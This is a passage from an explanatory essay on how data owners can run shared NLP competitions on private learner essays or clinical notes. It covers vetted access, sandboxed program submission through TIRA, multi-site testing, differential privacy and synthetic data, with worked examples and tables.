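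The notes are available through PhysioNet, a website for medical research data. To use MIMIC, people must complete a course on research with human subjects, get PhysioNet's approval and sign an agreement. Under PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*, anyone who publishes results must also publish the code. PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data License 1.5.0* requires users to report any details they find that might identify a person. The same rule would be useful for learner corpora, because programs that look for personal details still miss some.

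The requirements did not keep teams away. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 teams in the first subtask and 15 in the last. The 2025 competition had a single task and drew 29 teams, according to *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, 2025). MultiGEC required less paperwork and drew only four teams, but medical language technology is a larger field, and many teams probably already had access to MIMIC.

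The test answers are secret, and each team could have at most three submissions scored, as Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026) report in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*. The Yale-DM-Lab team also couldn't calculate one of the official metrics during development because access to the official scoring environment was restricted (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). An owner who restricts the data should therefore at least choose metrics that teams can run themselves.

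### May users send the notes to a commercial model?

Many of the strongest language models run only on their makers' servers, so researchers have to send their data there to use them. PhysioNet's agreement forbids sharing data with third parties. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out OpenAI's own service but suggested Microsoft's Azure, which runs the same models, if users opted out of having staff review their data.

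PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) is more cautious. It strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own computers. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure that it doesn't store the notes, and should check that it doesn't train on them or let staff read them. PhysioNet points out that even services promising "zero data retention" may keep copies in logs or caches. It no longer recommends a provider and says it can't verify what any of them do. This leaves researchers responsible for how a service handles the notes, although they can't inspect it either.

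The results of ArchEHR-QA 2026 give some idea of how much a ban on commercial models would lower scores. The table shows scores for answer generation, where the winning team scored 36.3.

| Team | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural1.5 | GPT-4.1, through Azure | 35.2 |
| HealthNLP_Retrievers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| QU-NLP | Qwen3-4B, an open model, fine-tuned | 32.9 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, through Azure | 31.9 |

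The model in *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) has only four billion parameters, yet it scored higher than the GPT-5 system that Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*. Style may explain part of the difference, because the metrics compare a system's wording with a clinician's, and QU-NLP had trained its model on the 20 practice cases to learn how such answers sound. The test also had only 47 cases, so a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one system is better.

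Yurt and colleagues entered all four subtasks without using any outside service and scored above average in two. They did most of the work on a laptop, but the largest model needed a desktop computer with 96 gigabytes of memory. Teams can therefore compete using local models. However, these results don't show how local models compare with the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so a ban on outside services might lower scores more now.

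Commercial services can also refuse sensitive texts. Across 40 experiments, Arvan and colleagues found 11 cases for which Azure sometimes returned nothing, and eight that the model itself declined to process because of their content. Retrying usually fixed the empty responses but not the refusals. Essays about war or abuse might cause similar refusals, and a system that skips them would score lower for reasons unrelated to its grammar.

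### One submission through TIRA

Instead of sending out the data, an owner can ask teams to send in their programs. TIRA, a platform run by German universities, has handled such submissions since 2012. Suppose that a team has built a program that corrects Swedish essays and wants to test it on a hidden collection. Fröbe, Wiegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Integration for Reproducible Shared Tasks with TIRA.io*, describe the steps:

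1. The team packs the program, its model and all other software it needs into a Docker image, a package that runs the same way on different computers.
2. It tests the image on its own computer with public practice essays. TIRA provides a command that imitates the conditions of the real run.
3. It uploads the image to a private storage area, where TIRA fixes the version so that nobody can change it later.
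4. TIRA copies the hidden essays into a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and runs the program there.
5. TIRA saves the program's corrections. Only then does it copy the reference corrections into a second sandbox, where the organizers' scoring program compares the two.
6. The organizers decide when the team gets to see its score.

The program finishes before the reference corrections arrive, so it can't copy them. It also has no internet access, so it can't send the essays to anyone. To set up such a task, the owner has to supply practice data with answers, the hidden test data, a scoring program and, ideally, a simple system for newcomers to start from. Fröbe and colleagues say that importing all this takes 15 minutes, presumably not counting the time needed to prepare it.

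Getting other people's programs to run used to take a lot of work. In 2013 the organizers of one competition exchanged 1,493 emails with participants to get 58 programs running, or about 26 emails per program, as Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2019) recall in *TIRA Integrated Research Architecture*. TIRA now lets teams start their own runs and fix their own errors. The problem hasn't gone away, though. PhysioNet runs a yearly competition that also takes programs, and its *Submission instructions for the 2026 Challenge* still address the complaint "It works on my computer."

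When teams can submit either a program or a file of results, many prefer the file, which is less work. TIRA handled two tasks at the SemEval workshop in 2023, and 71 of 170 registered teams submitted something, according to *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues, 2023). The poster by Fröbe, Wiegmann and colleagues appears to show that only 7 of 41 active teams in one task submitted a program, compared with 21 of 31 in the other. The rest had evidently uploaded files of results. An owner who insists on programs should therefore expect fewer entries.

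Computing power is another limit. In 2023 TIRA had 24 dedicated graphics processors, each with eight gigabytes of memory. MultiGEC's winning team used a model with nine billion parameters, which takes up about 18 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 4.5 gigabytes and fit on one of these processors, perhaps with some loss of quality. The *Submission instructions* for HECKTOR 2026, a medical imaging competition, similarly limit a program to 10 gigabytes in size, one processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and 25 minutes of running time.

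### Hospital records that not even participants saw

The DREAM challenges, a series of biomedical competitions, used this approach with patient records at the University of Washington. Teams had to predict which patients would die within six months. They first tried their programs on artificial records in the same format. The organizers then trained and tested the programs on the real records inside the university's system, so no team saw a real patient's data.

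Teams working this way can't look at the cases their system got wrong, although researchers usually find out what to improve by doing so. For learner essays, the owner could partly make up for this by reporting results for each type of error. A team could then find out, without seeing a single sentence, that its program misses most wrong prepositions. The owner would have to leave rare types out of the report, because a result based on one or two errors comes close to describing a particular learner's essay.

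### What can a participant learn from a score?

In grammatical error correction, a program's output is almost a full copy of the essays, so the organizers can't return it to the team or publish it as BEA-2019 did. They also have to withhold error messages, or at least read them before sending them to the team, because a program can print essay text in them.

Even a single score can reveal something about the essays. Suppose a man wonders whether the collection includes an essay by a former classmate who used to drive a bus in Mogadishu. He submits a program that corrects the essays normally but returns them all unchanged if any contains the word "Mogadishu". If his score is zero, he knows that at least one essay mentions the city.

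The organizers could notice this by reading the code or looking at the output, and a limit on submissions would keep him from asking many such questions. But nobody can find a large neural network's hidden behaviors by reading its code. It is safer to restart the program for every essay and delete everything it has stored, so that a word in one essay can't change its behavior on the other 499. SuperGLUE has to rely on teams not to share information between examples, but a sandbox can enforce this.

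### Several owners who keep their own data

If several universities have learner essays that none of them may share, researchers can send a program to each university to be tested there. MedPerf, an open-source platform for testing medical AI, works this way. The organizers and hospitals first agree on a data format and a scoring program. Each hospital then downloads a system, runs it on its own patients' data, checks the results and sends back only those results. Researchers have used the platform to compare programs that outline brain tumors in scans.

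For grammatical error correction, the universities should return counts instead of finished scores. In this invented example, one system visits two of them:

| University | Essays | Right changes | Wrong changes | Missed errors | *F*₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 600 | 200 | 900 | 0.64 |
| Second | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 0.38 |
| Both, counts added | 500 | 650 | 250 | 1,100 | 0.61 |

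The average of the two universities' scores is 0.51, but the score calculated from their combined counts is 0.61. The average gives both universities equal weight, while the combined score gives every change equal weight. The organizers have to choose one method before the competition because the ranking may depend on it.

Testing at several sites covers more kinds of learners than any one owner could offer, but it also multiplies the work. MultiGEC had 29 data providers, and if each ran ten systems, they would have to manage 290 runs. Every site needs suitable computers and somebody who can use them. A mistake at one site is hard to notice because nobody else can repeat its run. The method has no advantage for a single corpus of 500 essays unless the essays are already spread over several schools that won't release them.

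### When the model is secret too

A team that sends its program to 29 sites gives each site a copy of its model. This doesn't matter for open models, but a company won't hand out a model that was very expensive to train.

Some processors can keep a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the people who run the computer can't read them. The processor also produces a signed report of which software is running. The essay owner and the company can each check this report before sending the key to their encrypted files. The program then corrects the essays, calculates the score and outputs only that score.

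Both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to get secrets out of such hardware. The signed report also helps only if the essay owner knows what the software does, because the report would be accurate even if the software sent a copy of each essay to the company. Other methods compute directly on encrypted data and need no special processor, but they have generally been far too slow for large language models.

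A company is unlikely to install its best model on a university's computer for the sake of 500 essays. The university could more realistically send the essays to protected hardware that the company runs for all its customers. The essays would then leave the university, and the conditions for sending personal data out of Europe may apply.

### What organizers do about commercial models

A sandbox without internet access excludes every model that runs on its maker's servers, so some organizers have made exceptions. A 2025 TIRA competition had one task on generating text with advertisements in it and another on detecting them. Heineking (2025), in *[Advertisement-in-Retrieval-Augmented-Generation] Test Datasets*, told participants that the organizers had published the test set for the first task so that teams could use commercial models. The test set for the second task stayed inside TIRA.

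PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* dropped the sandbox entirely, although TIRA was built partly for PAN. The 16 participating teams received the test data and submitted their predictions as files. Neither competition had sensitive data, so the organizers lost only some protection against cheating. If an owner of private essays released them this way, the learners would also lose their privacy.

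Such an owner could run the commercial models without showing teams the essays. Teams would submit written instructions for the model, and the owner would send them to the company with each essay. The ARC Prize Foundation does something close to this with its semi-private games. The owner would have to trust one company instead of dozens of researchers, but would also have to pay for the runs and have the learners' permission. Teams that fine-tune their own models could use the sandbox, and both groups could appear in one ranking.

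### Adding noise to the scores

Published scores can also reveal information about a single essay when the collection changes. Suppose a system averages 62.00 points on 500 essays. If one learner withdraws and the average on the remaining 499 is 62.04, anyone can work out that the missing essay scored about 500 × 62.00 − 499 × 62.04 = 42 points, give or take five because of rounding. Revealing this score is fairly harmless, but a detailed breakdown by error type could reveal more.

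Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against such conclusions. Let *D* and *D′* be two versions of the collection that differ in only one learner's essay, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the published score, including some random noise. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

Swapping one learner's essay for another then cannot make any result much more likely. With *ε* = 0.1, the swap can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from a published score about whether a particular essay is in the collection. The factor rises to 2.7 with *ε* = 1 and to nearly 3,000 with *ε* = 8, at which point the guarantee is very weak.

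The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one essay. If each of the 500 essays gets between 0 and 100 points and the program scores each one without using the others, replacing an essay changes the average by at most 100/500 = 0.2 points. A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, with an average size of 0.2/*ε*. For one score with *ε* = 1, that is 0.2 points.

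Every further score reveals a little more. In the simplest calculation, the values of *ε* add up, so the owner has to divide the total among all the scores:

| Published scores, total *ε* = 1 | Average noise in each score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 points |
| 20 (one for each of 20 teams) | 4 points |
| 72 (one SuperGLUE team's yearly limit) | 14.4 points |

Better methods reduce the noise when there are many scores, but not enough to preserve a ranking as close as that of BEA-2019, where less than half a point separated the top two. A collection of 50,000 essays would need only a hundredth of the noise that 500 essays need. With 500 essays, differential privacy suits a final competition with a few entries much better than a leaderboard that stays open for years. Organizers might decide that average scores reveal so little that a submission limit is enough protection.

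### Could synthetic essays replace real ones?

The owner could also publish synthetic essays, for example by fine-tuning a language model on the real essays and having it write new ones. To get differential privacy, the training program limits how much each essay can change the model at each step and adds noise to the changes. The guarantee then covers everything the model writes, however often people use the synthetic essays, so the privacy risk doesn't grow with each submission as it does when the owner releases scores.

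Without such a guarantee, the model may repeat sentences it has learned. In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet asks people to assume that any dataset or model derived from MIMIC contains sensitive information, and to share it only under MIMIC's agreement.

With 500 essays, a strong privacy guarantee requires so much noise that the model would learn little about how these learners write. It would lose the rare errors first, because the noise is meant to hide what any single learner did. A mistake like "Danska" for Denmark would probably disappear.

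The alternative is to insert errors into correct, non-sensitive sentences. This needs no model of the learners and supplies the right corrections automatically, but the errors may be unrealistic. The MultiGED-2023 team that trained only on artificial errors found far fewer of the wrong words in real Swedish learner sentences than the winner did. If the test set had contained similar artificial errors, that team would probably have done far better and might have won.

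Synthetic hospital notes didn't make up for a shortage of real ones either. Yurt and colleagues had a language model write 200 new cases based on the 20 practice cases of ArchEHR-QA and used them to train a classifier. An existing model that they hadn't trained on the task found relevant sentences better than the classifier did. Both results are about training, however, and a collection that is poor for training might still rank systems correctly.

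An owner can check this directly by running several systems on both collections and comparing the rankings. Kendall's *τ* is a common measure for this:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose five systems rank A, B, C, D, E on real essays and B, A, C, E, D on synthetic ones. Eight of the ten pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed, so *τ* is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The synthetic essays would still separate the strong systems from the weak, but the wrong system would come first. The owner should include systems trained on artificial errors in this check, since they are the most likely to gain an unfair advantage, and repeat the check when new kinds of systems appear.

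### Five hundred learner essays

The table applies each arrangement to one university that has 500 corrected essays, roughly the size of SweLL's corrected part.

| Arrangement | What the owner has to build | Who could take part | What participants could learn about the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | An application procedure, an agreement and a scoring page | Researchers whose institutions can sign, mostly with local models | Everything in the test essays except the corrections |
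| Programs sent to the owner | Practice essays, a scoring program and a computer with a good graphics processor | Anyone who can package an open model | The scores, and possibly whether a certain word occurs |
| Testing at several sites | The same at every site, plus a common format | The same teams, if they let every site have their model | A score for each site, which reveals more if the site is small |
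| Protected hardware | The same as for submitted programs, plus encryption and a way to check the signed report | Also companies with secret models, if they cooperate | The scores, if the hardware is secure |
| Synthetic essays | A text generator and a comparison with the real essays | Anyone, with any model | Little, if the guarantee is strong |

Vetted access is the easiest to start with. The owner doesn't have to program the application system, because PhysioNet's is open-source. *Health Data Nexus* describes a medical data platform that reused it, though only after significant changes. For a few dozen applicants a year, an email address and a form would be enough. But this arrangement depends most on trust, because each approved person can read all the essays.

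If teams submit their programs to the data's owner, the owner needs practice essays that anyone may read. These could be synthetic, because they only have to show teams the format and help them find technical errors, as DREAM's artificial records did. Whether they rank systems correctly matters much less. Teams could train on the learner texts that are already public.

Running the tests would take a modest amount of computing time. SweLL's corrected essays have about 290 words and punctuation marks each, so 500 essays have about 145,000. A program that processes 30 words or marks a second would need about 80 minutes. Many medical competitions allow less time than that, but one computer could still test a dozen such systems in a day.

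The owner should also decide in advance how many scores to release. CHIMERA-Agent, a medical competition that runs submitted programs offline, gives each team five tries on a validation set and one on the test set. A university could reserve 100 essays for validation and 400 for the final test. A team would then find out early whether its program works, but could not adapt it to the final test.

A sandbox makes most sense for essays that nobody outside the university has seen. SweLL's corrected essays no longer qualify, because MultiGEC's users already have copies. The owners could still use a sandbox for essays they collect from now on, and tell learners at the start that other researchers' programs will process their texts but that those researchers will see only the scores.
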